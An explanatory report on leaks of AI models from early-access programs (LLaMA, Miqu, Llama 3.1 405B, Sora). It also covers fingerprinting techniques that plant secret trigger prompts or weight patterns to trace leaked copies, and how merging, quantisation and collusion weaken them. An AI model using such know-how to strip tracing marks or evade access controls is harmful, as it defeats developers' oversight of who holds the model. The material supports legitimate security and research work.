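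The formula's greatest weakness is that nobody knows p, and the known leaks are a poor basis for estimating it. The formula is still useful for comparing programs. Whatever p was, Meta's approval of hundreds of recipients was far riskier than OpenAI's four contracts.

### Predicted harms and recorded ones

After the leak, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish told his followers to "get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", The Verge reported. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that nobody fully knew what such models could do, so each widely distributed model was another chance for someone to find a dangerous ability in it. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up with the worst of both worlds because the model was still closed to most of the public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out".

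The senators compared LLaMA with ChatGPT by asking each to write a letter as someone's son who needs money to get out of trouble. ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote the letter. The comparison is fair as a criticism of LLaMA's safeguards, since the model had not been trained to refuse any requests. It shows what a fraudster could do with LLaMA, but it is not an actual case of fraud.

The misuse recorded by mid-2023 was minor by comparison. The senators cited users who had LLaMA write Tinder profiles and carry on conversations there. They also cited Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford University researchers built from LLaMA and took offline soon after its launch because it gave false and troubling answers. A third case was BasedGPT, a LLaMA chatbot on the messaging service Discord, which users prompted to produce hate speech. Its maker, Alfredo Ortega, was a 4chan user, but he said he had downloaded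 the model legitimately, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. If so, only the Tinder case is closely connected to the leak.

In a blog post that The Verge quoted that March, the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had made the same observation about language models in general. They wrote that people had long predicted a wave of malicious use, but there did not seem to be any documented cases. They defined malicious use narrowly, excluding students who cheat and websites that fill up with AI-written text, because the people responsible do not mean to cause harm.

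Some harm from leaked copies could easily have gone unrecorded, because a phishing email doesn't show which model wrote it and a criminal with a private copy leaves no logs with Meta. The thin record is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for most products. Still, there are reasons to think the harm was small. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had built anti-spam systems before founding the AI company Together, told VentureBeat that spammers had much cheaper ways to write their messages. The model was also awkward to use in the early weeks, because it had not been trained as a chatbot and the largest version needed hardware that few people owned.

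Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, acknowledged that people could use LLaMA for spam or disinformation but did not consider the risk unacceptable. The LLaMA models were smaller and less capable than the best from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and not dramatically larger than models anyone could already download. He pointed out that an institute in the United Arab Emirates had since published Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model that he considered better. He thought such models would have spread at about the same pace without LLaMA.

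Presser made a similar argument in his guide, writing that people had called GPT-2 dangerous in 2019 and that hardly anyone cared about it four years later. This is a reasonable reply to people who feared LLaMA itself, but a bad rule for later models, since GPT-2 turned out to be harmless partly because it was weak.

One harm from the leak did not depend on anyone misusing the model. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that ignoring the terms of a release made in good faith would damage trust between companies and researchers and make others less willing to share. She was not defending secrecy for its own sake, since EleutherAI gives its own models away.

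### The research that followed

People began adapting LLaMA to cheaper machines within days. At 16 bits per weight, the 65-billion-parameter model needs about 130 gigabytes, more than any single graphics processor of the time could hold. Storing the weights at 8 bits instead, a form of quantisation, halves that. One user told Presser that the quantised model ran on a single 80-gigabyte processor rented for $1.50 an hour. Others ran the smaller versions on gaming hardware, and the programmer Simon Willison got the 13-billion-parameter model working on a laptop.

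Presser found that early users had been disappointed with the model because of the settings in Meta's sample code. The code chose each next word too randomly and did nothing to discourage repetition, so the output rambled or repeated itself. After he changed those settings, he thought the model came close to GPT-3. His work depended on the leak, because he had used the leaker's link to get the files. The work took only a few days, and an approved researcher could have made the same discovery, but nobody with access had publicised a fix before then.

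Some of what people built on LLaMA that spring did not depend on the leak. The best-known example is Stanford's Alpaca, a LLaMA model that researchers trained further to follow instructions, using examples that an OpenAI model had generated. They worked within Meta's research program and held back the new weights while they discussed releasing them with the company.

Other projects did not need Meta's weights, leaked or not. Together's RedPajama project rebuilt LLaMA's training data from the published description so that people could train their own open models.

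The popular program llama.cpp, which runs LLaMA on ordinary computers, is harder to classify. Its code was separate from the weights, and in April a developer of the project, Justine (2023), told new users to request access from Meta. The volunteers who wrote and tested the program could have had approval, but it seems likely that many users did not and ran it with the leaked weights.

These cases suggest that the leak widened participation more than it produced particular discoveries. Approved researchers could have done most of this work, but more slowly and with fewer people trying things. The benefit also went disproportionately to people willing to ignore the licence. *Runaway LLaMA* notes the irony that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers, such as Stanford's, obeyed Meta's rules.

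### Llama 2

On 18 July 2023, about four and a half months after the torrent, Meta released Llama 2. This time it offered the weights free for research and commercial use, and included versions trained for conversation. The model was available from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Hugging Face, and Meta reported more than 150,000 download requests in the first week. However, any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the time of the release had to ask Meta for a separate licence. Fortune (2023) described this condition as a way to lock out rivals.

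Llama 2 also came with some of the precautions the senators had found missing. Meta had paid outsiders to look for faults in the chat versions by attacking them. It published its testing methods, a guide to responsible use and a policy on forbidden uses.

Meta said in its announcement that it was opening Llama 2 because outside developers find and fix problems faster, people without large budgets get to use the technology, and researchers had shown "huge demand" for the first model. Zuckerberg said that open source "drives innovation". Meta did not connect the release to the leak, but the leak may still have influenced the decision. By July Meta had seen outsiders improve LLaMA at no cost to the company, and had found that it could not restrict the files. However, Meta had been giving researchers large models since OPT-175B, and it spoke of "democratizing access" to AI a week before the leak,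 so it might well have opened Llama 2 even if LLaMA had not leaked.

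## The Miqu leak from a Mistral customer, January 2024

The Paris start-up Mistral became known for language models that anyone could download. In December 2023 it also began selling API access to a stronger model, Mistral Medium, without releasing its weights. At the end of January 2024, a model whose answers closely resembled Mistral Medium's appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral traced the leak to an employee of one of its early customers.

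### An unexplained upload

On or about 28 January 2024, an account called Miqu Dev posted a model named miqu-1-70b, according to VentureBeat. The same day, an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link to the files on 4chan. The accompanying 491-byte description, miqudev's *miqu 70b*, called the model the "First model in the potential series" and warned people not to change one technical setting. It did not include a licence or identify who had trained the model.

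The description told users to write their prompts in Mistral's format, which led people to speculate about the model's origin. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized". Mistral had recently released its best open model, Mixtral, by posting a torrent without explanation, so some people suspected the company of leaking its own model as a stunt. Others suspected an employee or a customer.

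It could also have been a hoax, with someone training another model to imitate Mistral's. A user called Teortaxes argued against this on 30 January, in a post that Dataconomy (2024) reproduced. Teortaxes compared miqu-1-70b with Mistral Medium, which was available on a public test site, and found their answers identically worded, even in Russian. A hoaxer might have prepared the model for well-known puzzles, but probably wouldn't have made it match Mistral Medium's Russian.

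### What users measured

Volunteers ran most of the early tests. On 31 January a user called anton reported that the model came just behind Mistral Medium on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and solved about 61% of the programming problems in HumanEval. Second State, a company that makes software for running models locally, quoted these figures on its blog. VentureBeat reported that the model came close to GPT-4, then the leader, on EQ-Bench, which tests how well a model understands emotions.

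Another anonymous user, 152334H, published fuller results in *added NOMERGE license*, reporting 74.0% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and 70.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which used the same six tests for every submitted model, the same copy scored 75.5% on MMLU, 67.7% on GSM8K and 76.6% on average. The MMLU scores probably differ partly because the leaderboard showed the model five worked examples before each question, while 152334H showed it none.

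The comparisons with Mistral's own models were less consistent. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, the leaked model matched or beat Mixtral on most of the community's tests and beat Mistral Medium on some. These were quick tests by enthusiasts, and 152334H admitted not knowing why the error margins on MMLU were so wide. The results show that the model was among the strongest anyone could download in early 2024, but they are too rough to rank it exactly against Mistral Medium.

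### How quantisation shrank the files

The "70b" in the name refers to roughly 70 billion weights. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so the full model takes about 140 gigabytes. At 5 bits per weight, it takes about 44 gigabytes.

Quantisation saves this space by rounding. Five bits can distinguish 32 values, whereas 16 bits can distinguish 65,536. The software divides the weights into small blocks and spreads 32 evenly spaced levels over the range of each block. If the weights in a block lie between −0.16 and 0.15, the levels are 0.01 apart, and a weight of 0.0734 becomes 0.07. The file must also record where each block's levels start and how far apart they are, and the software usually keeps some sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. Real files are therefore larger than the simple sum suggests, as the three that miqudev, in *miqu-1-70b*, uploaded show:

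| Version | Size by the simple sum | Actual size | Average bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (not uploaded) | 140 GB | | |
| 5-bit | 44 GB | 48.8 GB | 5.6 |
| 4-bit | 35 GB | 41.4 GB | 4.7 |
| 2-bit | 17.5 GB | 25.5 GB | 2.9 |

The smaller files were easier to copy than the 16-bit model. At 11 megabytes a second, the speed Presser assumed for LLaMA, the 16-bit model would take about three and a half hours to download and the 5-bit file about an hour and a quarter. An employee could carry the 5-bit file out of an office on a cheap memory stick.

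They were also easier to run. The 16-bit model needs at least two of the 80-gigabyte processors that data centres used at the time, while the 4-bit file just fits into the combined memory of two good gaming cards. Second State ran the model on a small Nvidia computer in its office, and the 2-bit version answered a trick question about apples that a smaller Mistral model got wrong. One user claimed to run it without a graphics processor, on a server rented for $30 a month, and to get answers to shorter prompts in under a minute.

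The rounding loses information, and nobody can recover the original numbers from a quantised file. But the scores above come from a copy that 152334H made from the 5-bit file, so the model remained very good despite the rounding.

### What Mensch said, and what others could check

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder and chief executive, confirmed the leak on X on 31 January. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" for leaking a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. He said Mistral had retrained that model from Meta's Llama 2 as soon as it had its whole computing cluster, so that it could quickly start working with a few selected customers. The main training had finished about four months before the leak, on the day in September 2023 when Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B.

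Mensch's statement is good evidence that the model was Mistral's, because he had little reason to claim a leaked model that wasn't, and users had already noticed the similar phrasing. Anyone with the files could also check part of the story about Llama 2. The model has 80 layers and about 69 billion weights, the same as the largest Llama 2, and software written for Llama models loads it. The shared design doesn't prove that Mistral started from Meta's weights, though there is no particular reason to doubt it.

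Mensch is the only source for the account of the leaker. He did not name the customer or the employee, or explain how Mistral had identified them. The watermark might have led Mistral to the customer if each customer's copy was marked differently, but Mensch didn't say that the marks differed, and nobody outside the company seems to have publicly demonstrated the watermark. The account suited Mistral in some ways, since it blamed someone outside the company and made the loss sound small. Still, it is probably true, because a company that wants business customers would be unlikely to invent a leak by one of them.

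Mensch also did not say that the model was Mistral Medium. Many people took his post as a hint that it was, and Dataconomy's article calls the incident the "Mistral Medium leak". An earlier version from the same line fits the evidence better, since it would explain the shared phrasing, anton's slightly lower score and Mensch's description of an old model.

It is also unclear who quantised the files. In the Hugging Face discussion *Might consider attribution*, one user claimed that Mistral had given its partners only a quantised copy, and others begged miqudev for the 16-bit weights. None of the uploaded files was 16-bit, which suggests that the uploader never had that version. If so, Mistral had not shared its best copy with customers, though people still wanted the quantised one.

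Mensch did not explain why Mistral gave customers the model's files. One likely reason is that Mistral's API opened only in December, about three months after the main training finished, so the first customers could not have used it. Some businesses also prefer to run a model on their own computers because they don't want to send confidential data to another company.

### Mistral leaves the files up

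Meta had asked GitHub and Hugging Face to remove copies of LLaMA. Mensch instead proposed an edit to the leaked model's description, in a pull request titled "Might consider attribution" that the press called a comment. miqudev accepted it. The description grew from 491 bytes to about 8.5 kilobytes. A later version, *miqu 70b*, has the words "Leaked from" above a huge letter M drawn in blocks, which was apparently Mensch's contribution.

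The joke was well received, and several people in the discussion called the leak a publicity win for Mistral. But one angry user called the file a stolen early-access model that might have had serious faults. They told people demanding the full weights that most companies would have sent takedown notices and possibly sued. Another user reported the page to Hugging Face under the heading *Ethical issue(s)*, while others defended keeping it up, partly because the files had already spread.

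The weights had already spread before Mensch's post. Featherless' *miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024), a page from a company that runs models for paying customers, dates 152334H's converted copy to 30 January, the day before the post. A takedown would have removed the best-known copy and annoyed the programmers whose goodwill had helped build Mistral's reputation. Mistral would also have had a harder legal case to make than Meta, because it had built the model from Meta's weights and Mensch had described it as distributed "quite openly".

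The converted copy stored the 5-bit numbers in 16-bit form, which did not restore any precision but is the format that most tools for further training expect. The copy's page eventually listed 25 fine-tuned models and 50 merges, although 152334H had attached a licence that prohibited merging. Merges combine the weights of two or more models or repeat parts of one.

The user wolfram made one of these merges, *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, by stacking three overlapping sections of the model's 80 layers to form a larger model with 120. Wolfram joked that nobody should use it because it contained leaked weights, then argued that copyright does not cover weights. Midnight-Miqu, a storytelling merge from February 2024, came with a warning that it was suitable only for personal use because of the leak, yet it too appeared on a commercial service (Featherless, *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.0*, 2024).

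Users asked what licence covered the original upload, and in the discussion *License* one pointed out that without a licence they had no legal right to use it. Some asked Mensch to publish the model officially. There is no sign that Mistral did, although in 2026 it published the weights of a much later model in the same line, *Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B*. The leaked files were still on Hugging Face in April 2025, and a mirror of miqudev's page still had instructions for downloading them in May 2026.

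There is no public record of the employee or the customer being punished. The miqudev account was still active on 4 February, four days after Mensch's post, when its user closed a joke thread with the words "No desu, only miqu". The employer may have dismissed or disciplined the person privately, and Mistral may have ended the customer's access to later models, but neither company had much reason to announce it.

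### A contract with a company, files with its staff

Researchers who got LLaMA had usually requested it and accepted the terms themselves. At a business customer, an executive or a lawyer signs the contract, but engineers handle the files. The developer has judged whether the company is trustworthy, but it then relies on engineers whom the company hired for other reasons and whose names it may never learn.

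A company and its employees also have different things to lose. A company that leaks a supplier's model risks being sued, losing access to later models and damaging its reputation with other suppliers, so it has strong reasons to be careful. An employee who posts the files anonymously faces only a small part of that risk and gets whatever satisfaction the leak brings. The employee could be dismissed, but only if the employer finds out who did it. And if the contract is only between the two companies, the developer may find it easier to sue its own customer than the person who leaked, though suing a customer is unattractive for a young company.

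Counting only the companies that have a model's files understates the risk of a leak. Suppose a developer gives the files to five companies, and each gives 50 employees access. If each person independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 22%. If only one person at each company had access, it would be about 0.5%. These numbers are only illustrative, because Mensch did not say how many people at Mistral's customers could open the files.

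David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, made the same point in Fortune (2026) about a later program, Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies. He said unauthorized access "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at those companies probably had access to the model.

Businesses have some advantages over university laboratories. Many monitor their computers, limit who can open a folder and block memory sticks, and they can investigate their own staff. A developer could use these advantages by asking the customer for a short list of named employees and a record of every copy they make, but it would still have to trust the customer to keep the list honestly.

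### The early copy of Llama 3.1 405B

Another large model reportedly reached 4chan that summer. Meta released Llama 3.1, including a version with 405 billion weights, on 23 July 2024, according to the licence on Meta's *Llama-3.1-405B* (2024). That day, the GenAI360 newsletter *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reported that the largest version had "allegedly leaked" on Hugging Face the day before and was available through 4chan.

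*What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM*, a reposted NewBeeNLP article, has the best description of the files and gives their size as about 764 gigabytes. At 16 bits per weight, the model should take up 810 gigabytes. If the 764 are binary gigabytes, a unit about 7% larger that many programs use, the files would total 820 gigabytes, which is closer to the expected size. The size is thus consistent with a full, unquantised copy, but it does not show that the files were genuine. Both reports repeat what users had posted, and neither includes a confirmation from Meta, so the early copy is plausible but not properly verified.

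How it got out is unknown. NewBeeNLP suggests that the owner of a Hugging Face page failed to make the page private in time. If that is right, the leak was a publishing mistake like the one that exposed Anthropic's drafts. The page's owner could have been Meta, a partner preparing for the launch, or someone who already had a leaked copy. A tester may have been responsible, but the reports contain no evidence of that, so the case should not count as a known leak from an early-access program.

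The practical effect was small, because the public had the official files within about a day and few people could have run the leaked ones in the meantime. Willison noted on the day of the release that Meta had quantised the model from 16 bits to 8 so that it would fit on a single server. Even at 8 bits, it needed about 405 gigabytes of memory, more than eight times the size of the largest Miqu file.

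## Marking copies so that a leak can be traced

If a developer sends every tester an identical file, it can't tell from a leaked copy who passed it on. To trace leaks, the developer can make a small, deliberate change to the model that is different for each recipient. This is called a fingerprint, and it shows whose copy leaked. A watermark is a change that is the same in every copy, which helps prove whose model it is. Arthur Mensch's statement that Miqu was watermarked could refer to either.

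In *EmbTracker*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two questions, "is this our model?" and "which client leaked it?" The first was easy to answer in the LLaMA and Miqu cases, since neither Meta nor Mistral denied that the model was its own. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) cite both leaks in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*. They argue that proof of ownership shows only that somebody broke the rules, not which licensee did.

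Researchers use the two words loosely, and many say "watermark" even when the mark differs between recipients. Other watermarks label the text or video a model produces rather than a copy of the model, such as the visible mark on clips from OpenAI's Sora.

### Codes that survive collusion

The problem of tracing a leak is older than language models. In *Tracing Traitors*, Chor, Fiat and Naor (1994) designed schemes for finding the source when many people have authorised access to the same sensitive data. In pay television, one of their examples, a subscriber's decoder contains keys that unscramble the broadcast, and a dishonest subscriber could clone the decoder and sell the clones. The broadcaster therefore gives each decoder its own selection of keys. If it finds a pirate decoder, it accuses the subscriber whose keys best match those inside.

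*Efficient Trace and Revoke Schemes* describes a system that also lets a broadcaster cut off the keys it has traced, so the pirate decoders stop working at the next programme. A developer who traces a leaked model cannot disable the leaked copies this way.

Boneh and Shaw's *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data* extended the idea to software, documents, music and video. For example, a film distributor can cut a film into segments and make two almost identical versions of each, version 0 and version 1. Each customer gets a different combination, so each copy carries a string of 0s and 1s that viewers don't notice.

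Ten segments are enough for 1,000 customers, because ten bits give 2^10 = 1,024 different strings. This works as long as nobody combines copies. Suppose customer 5, whose string is 0000000101, compares copies of the film with customer 6, whose string is 0000000110. They find that only the last two segments differ, and they can use either version of each. If they choose version 1 both times, they get 0000000111, which is the string of customer 7, who was not involved.

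Boneh and Shaw designed longer codes that trace at least one of the colluders, with as small a chance of error as the distributor wants. Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, cut the length to roughly the square root of theirs. In his original version the number of bits is

m = 100 · c² · ⌈ln(1/ε)⌉

Here c is the largest number of colluders the code has to withstand, ε is the upper limit on the chance of accusing any one innocent recipient, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. For two colluders and an ε of 0.00001, ln(100,000) is about 11.5, which rounds up to 12, so the code needs 100 × 4 × 12 = 4,800 bits, 480 times as many as before. With the same ε, ten colluders would require 120,000 bits.

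The formula does not contain the number of recipients, but that number affects the risk of a false accusation. With 998 innocent recipients, the chance of accusing at least one of them could reach about 1%. The chance of catching neither colluder is below ε^(c/4), or about 0.3%. *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme*, by Blayer and Tassa, gives these guarantees in its restatement of Tardos's theorems. Blayer and Tassa assume more than two colluders to keep one quantity within range, but Tardos's own constants keep it within range for two as well.

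In Tardos's code, the distributor first picks a probability p for each position, often close to 0 or 1, and then gives each recipient a 1 there with that probability. To trace a leaked copy, the distributor scores each recipient at the positions where the copy has a 1. A recipient who also has a 1 there gains √((1−p)/p) points, and a recipient with a 0 loses √(p/(1−p)).

If p is 0.1, a person who shares the rare 1 gains three points and a person who has a 0 loses a third of a point. An innocent person averages zero, since 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0. The colluders supplied the bits in the leaked copy, so they tend to build up points. In the example with 4,800 bits, the distributor accuses anyone who scores more than 480.

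Blayer and Tassa proved that codes about a quarter as long as this bound requires are sufficient, and their simulations suggested that a sixteenth would do, which is 300 bits in this example. *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* describes two other codes that remove the risk of a false accusation altogether, but one handles only two colluders and the other needs an impractically large alphabet in place of 0s and 1s.

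Tardos's proof also assumes that colluders can change the mark only at positions where their copies differ. This is reasonable for a film but doubtful for a model, because someone who retrains or compresses a model may disturb marks at every position without knowing where they are.

Long codes fit easily in a model, since one with 8 billion weights has more than a million weights for each bit of a 4,800-bit code. It is harder to make marks that survive ordinary use of the model and don't make it worse.

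### Patterns in the weights and secret prompts

A developer can mark a model by slightly changing some of its weights in a pattern that differs for each recipient, and keeping a record of the patterns. If a copy leaks, the developer compares it with the original to identify the recipient. This requires the leaked files, so it works when someone posts them publicly, as happened with LLaMA and Miqu, but not when a company secretly runs a leaked model on its own servers and sells access.

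The other way is to train the model to give an unusual response to a secret prompt. The developer can then send that prompt to any suspicious service, as an ordinary user would, and check whether it gives that response.

Zhao and colleagues mark each copy of a model with a very small change. A language model stores a list of numbers for each word in its vocabulary. They train one such list to set off a chosen response, then store it under a different secret word in each recipient's copy. In the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, the list has 4,096 numbers, less than a millionth of the model. They report tracing rates near 100% and a change in typical performance of at most 1% to 2%.

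They study federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model and each receives copies of it during training. They assume that the recipients don't know about the marks and don't collude. *BlackCATT* (2026), another paper on federated learning, warns that the standard ways of embedding such marks are inherently vulnerable to collusion.

### How many secret prompts a model can learn

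In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues aimed to put thousands of secret prompts into one model. A developer needs many prompts, partly because testing a suspicious service with one may reveal it to whoever runs the service.

Earlier methods did not allow this. Some used strings of random words as prompts, which a service can easily recognise. Others paired ordinary English prompts with random responses. These pairs conflicted with the model's training, and its general quality fell significantly once it had learned more than 256 of them.

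Nasery and colleagues instead chose responses that are sensible but uncommon. They set aside the model's most likely next words, which together made up 80% of the probability, and picked at random from the three ranked just below them. One prompt begins a sentence about the vital role of proteins, and the marked model continues it with "as enzymes in the body". Before it was marked, the model gave the chosen responses with an average probability of 1.4%.

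An unmarked model might give a few of the responses by luck, so the developer has to test many prompts. Each response was a secret random choice among three, so an unmarked model has at most a one-in-three chance of matching it. If the developer tests 100 prompts, the chance that an unmarked model matches 60 or more is below one in a million by the paper's formula.

The team put 24,576 of these marks into the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 without a significant drop in its average score on six standard tests. The relative loss on three other models was about 5%, which the team considers low.

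The marks partly survived fine-tuning. The team trained the marked models twice through Alpaca's roughly 50,000 instruction examples. Afterwards, 77% of the marks still worked in a model with 1,024 marks, and just over 60% did in one with 8,192. When the team dropped the precautions that protect the model's general abilities during marking, 97% of the 1,024 marks survived, but the average test score fell from 61.1 to 58.0.

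Merging the marked model with another model removed more of the marks. When the team averaged it equally with Meta's instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1, 61% of the marks survived. When the marked model made up only a fifth of the merge, about 10% survived, though such a merge is mostly the other model. This matters because hobbyists made dozens of merges from Miqu.

Ordinary deployment can also hide the marks. Many services add the same instructions before every user's prompt, and when the team did this, the share of marks that worked fell from 99% to 55%. Training the model with such instructions during marking brought the share back above 98%. The team did not test quantisation, which is a serious gap because the Miqu leak consisted entirely of quantised files.

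To trace individual copies, they give each one a random selection of the marks, much as Tardos did with bits. They then accuse the recipient whose selection best fits the responses. They simulated 2,048 copies and groups of three colluders who compared their models' answers before replying. Tracing almost always found one of the three once there were more than 2,048 marks in total, or about 500 in each copy.

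The number of marks needed rises slowly with the number of copies, but very fast with the number of colluders. The paper's upper bound is about 20 times higher for three colluders than for two, and nearly 800 times higher for five than for three. Nasery and colleagues expect groups to stay small, because running several models for every prompt multiplies the colluders' costs. That argument does not apply to colluders who first combine their files into one model.

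### Fingerprints for 10,000 licensees

Liu and colleagues tested their fingerprinting method against colluders who average their files. The method is for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. It leaves the experts and the router unchanged, and makes small changes to earlier parts of the model so that a secret prompt leads the router to a particular expert. Sixteen secret prompts with four possible experts each give 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, different fingerprints.

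The developer trains 64 small modules once, one for each combination of prompt and expert. It can then make each recipient's copy without further training by adding the 16 modules that represent that recipient's code. For OLMoE, the smallest of the five models in the study, training the modules took 1.3 hours on one data-centre graphics processor. Each copy then took 0.6 seconds to make on a desktop computer.

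Liu and colleagues always identified the right recipient from an unaltered file, with as many as 10,000 recipients to choose from. When they could see only the text that a marked model produced, they recovered the whole code in 234 of 240 attempts.

They call the loss of quality negligible, and on average the marked models kept 96.9% of their accuracy on four kinds of task. But the loss was uneven, and in two cases it was large enough that a paying customer might well object. Moonlight, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from 55.8% to 49.9% on a programming test, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from 45.7% to 38.3% on reading comprehension.

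The marks largely survived quantisation. Liu and colleagues recovered every mark at 3 bits per weight by reading the weights directly, with all three quantisation methods they tried. From text alone, they could read at least 84% of the code positions at 4 bits. Miqu's largest file had 5.6 bits per weight, so a similar mark might have survived in it, although this method would not suit a model without experts.

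The evidence on fine-tuning is weaker. At least 98% of the positions remained readable, but the training ran for only 300 steps of two examples each, a small fraction of what Nasery and colleagues used. The main robustness tests also did not include merging with an unrelated model.

To simulate collusion, the team averaged the weights of up to 100 marked copies and tried to identify the recipients. The table shows the largest groups from which the team identified at least one member in every trial.

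| Code | 100 licensees | 1,000 licensees | 10,000 licensees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 positions, 4 symbols | 8 | 3 | none |
| 16 positions, 4 symbols | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| 32 positions, 4 symbols | 100 | 20 | 8 |
| 12 positions, 16 symbols | 100 | 64 | 20 |

The standard code, with 16 positions and 4 symbols, holds only 32 bits, yet it withstood five colluders among 10,000 licensees. Tardos's formula gives a length of tens of thousands of bits for five colluders. The difference is largely because the colluders here average their files, which leaves a share of each person's marks that the developer can measure. Tardos's guarantee also covers colluders who choose freely between their versions at each position, which is harder to defend against, so the table does not show that the code would withstand every group of five.

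Both teams tested their own methods, and a determined leaker might find a weakness that the inventors missed. Neither paper reports a test on a real leak.

### Tracing access to a hosted model

A developer that hosts its model has no copies to mark, but it can use its logs to trace a leak if each tester has a separate credential. When someone publishes a suspicious answer, the developer can search the logs for the account that received it. Liu and colleagues mention methods that hide a user's identifier in the text a model generates, though editing or rewriting the text can damage these marks.

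Requests from many places are one sign of a shared key. If a tester sets up a public web page that uses the key, every request comes from the same server, but the number and variety of prompts soon look unlike one person's work.

Some of these patterns have innocent causes. A safety evaluator may send thousands of automated prompts from rented computers in several regions, which looks a lot like people sharing a key. If testers describe their plans beforehand, the developer can compare the log with those plans.

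If forty employees of a customer share one key, the log can identify only the company, and suspending the key cuts off all forty. Individual keys narrow the search, but employees can still lend their logins. *ZK-Trace* (2026), a paper on tracing copies of a model that monitors interference with satellite navigation, acknowledges that fingerprints cannot prevent voluntary credential sharing either, and leaves that to separate controls such as revocation.

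### What tracing can deter

A mark identifies the copy that leaked, but the developer needs other evidence to identify the person who leaked it, since a colleague or a thief may have taken the file from a careful recipient. A developer could mark a separate copy for each employee of a customer, which would be little work if each copy takes only seconds to make. Colleagues might still share whichever copy is most convenient.

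An accused recipient could also blame the developer, whose staff can recreate any marked copy. Nasery and colleagues propose deriving the secret responses cryptographically, so that nobody can falsely claim to own a model. This would not show whether a marked copy leaked from the recipient or from the developer.

Blayer and Tassa argue that accusing an innocent person is much worse than missing a guilty one. They would accept a 50% chance of missing the pirates in a given case, because pirates tend to reoffend and the distributor will catch them eventually. That makes sense for pay television, where a pirate has to keep supplying new material, but someone who leaks a model's weights only has to do it once.

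Tracing also begins only after the leak, when it is too late to get the model back. A fingerprint is therefore useful mostly because it deters people from leaking, as Boneh and Shaw expected the threat of detection to do.

Marks can deter leaks only if recipients know their copies carry them. Zhao and colleagues assume that recipients don't know, which makes the marks safer from tampering. A developer can get much of both benefits by announcing that every copy is different while keeping the details secret.

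For marking to deter leaks, recipients also have to expect consequences. If a tester believes the developer has a 90% chance of tracing a leak but only a 10% chance of then acting on it, the tester's expected risk of punishment is 9%. There is no public record of anyone being punished for the LLaMA or Miqu leaks, so a tester could reasonably think a developer is unlikely to act. Some leakers also want the public to know who they are, so being traced doesn't threaten them.

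## Artists open Sora to the public, November 2024

On 26 November 2024, a group of artists testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, put up a web page that let anyone use it. In an open letter on the same page, *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues accused the company of exploiting its testers. OpenAI cut off access after about three hours. Several of the leakers gave their names the same day, unlike those who leaked Stable Diffusion, LLaMA or Miqu, whom nobody has publicly identified.

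### What OpenAI offered its testers

In February 2024, OpenAI announced Sora, a model that turns a written description into a short video. It invited visual artists, designers and filmmakers to try the model but did not release it to the public. According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), a report on the model's risks and safeguards, more than 300 of these users in over 60 countries made more than 500,000 requests in nine months. That is an average of roughly 1,700 requests each, though a few heavy users may have made many of them.

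The artists wrote that OpenAI had promised them a role as "early testers, red teamers and creative partners". Red teamers try to get around a model's safeguards to find weaknesses. OpenAI describes the red teamers separately from the artists, and says they worked in nine countries and tested more than 15,000 videos between September and December. Some people may have belonged to both groups.

Testers could use Sora for free and without limits, but OpenAI did not pay them a wage. It planned to choose a few of them through a competition and show their films. The company also mentioned grants and events for artists, and Artnet's *Artists With Early Access to A.I. Tool Release Blistering Open Letter* notes that OpenAI had appointed a resident artist, Alexander Reben. It is unclear how many testers received any money.

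Accounts differ on what testers were allowed to say. The artists said OpenAI had to approve every clip before they shared it. André Allen Anjos, a musician in the program who performs as RAC, said a non-disclosure agreement limited what he could tell the press. But in TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s Sora video generator appears to have leaked*, an OpenAI spokesperson said artists had "no obligations" beyond using Sora responsibly and keeping confidential details private during development. The spokesperson did not explain what counted as responsible or confidential.

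The agreement the Sora artists signed does not seem to be public. OpenAI published its general early-access terms the same year, but the artists may have signed different ones.

### Three hours on Hugging Face

The artists published their page on Hugging Face under the account name PR-Puppets. When a visitor typed a description, the page sent it to OpenAI's API with a tester's credential, so OpenAI's servers treated the request as the tester's and returned a video. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) reports that Tibor Blaho, a developer who examined the page's code, found that it used fixed login data.

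Visitors probably never saw the credential. One user on X suggested that people copy the page but said his own attempt had failed, which would make sense if the artists had stored the credential separately from the code. In that case, OpenAI had to deal with only one page rather than hundreds of strangers with working keys.

The page produced clips of up to ten seconds, and a long queue soon formed. In *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (2024), Elwes puts the total at 217 videos, or at most 36 minutes of footage. The testers had made about 2,300 requests for every video the public made that morning.

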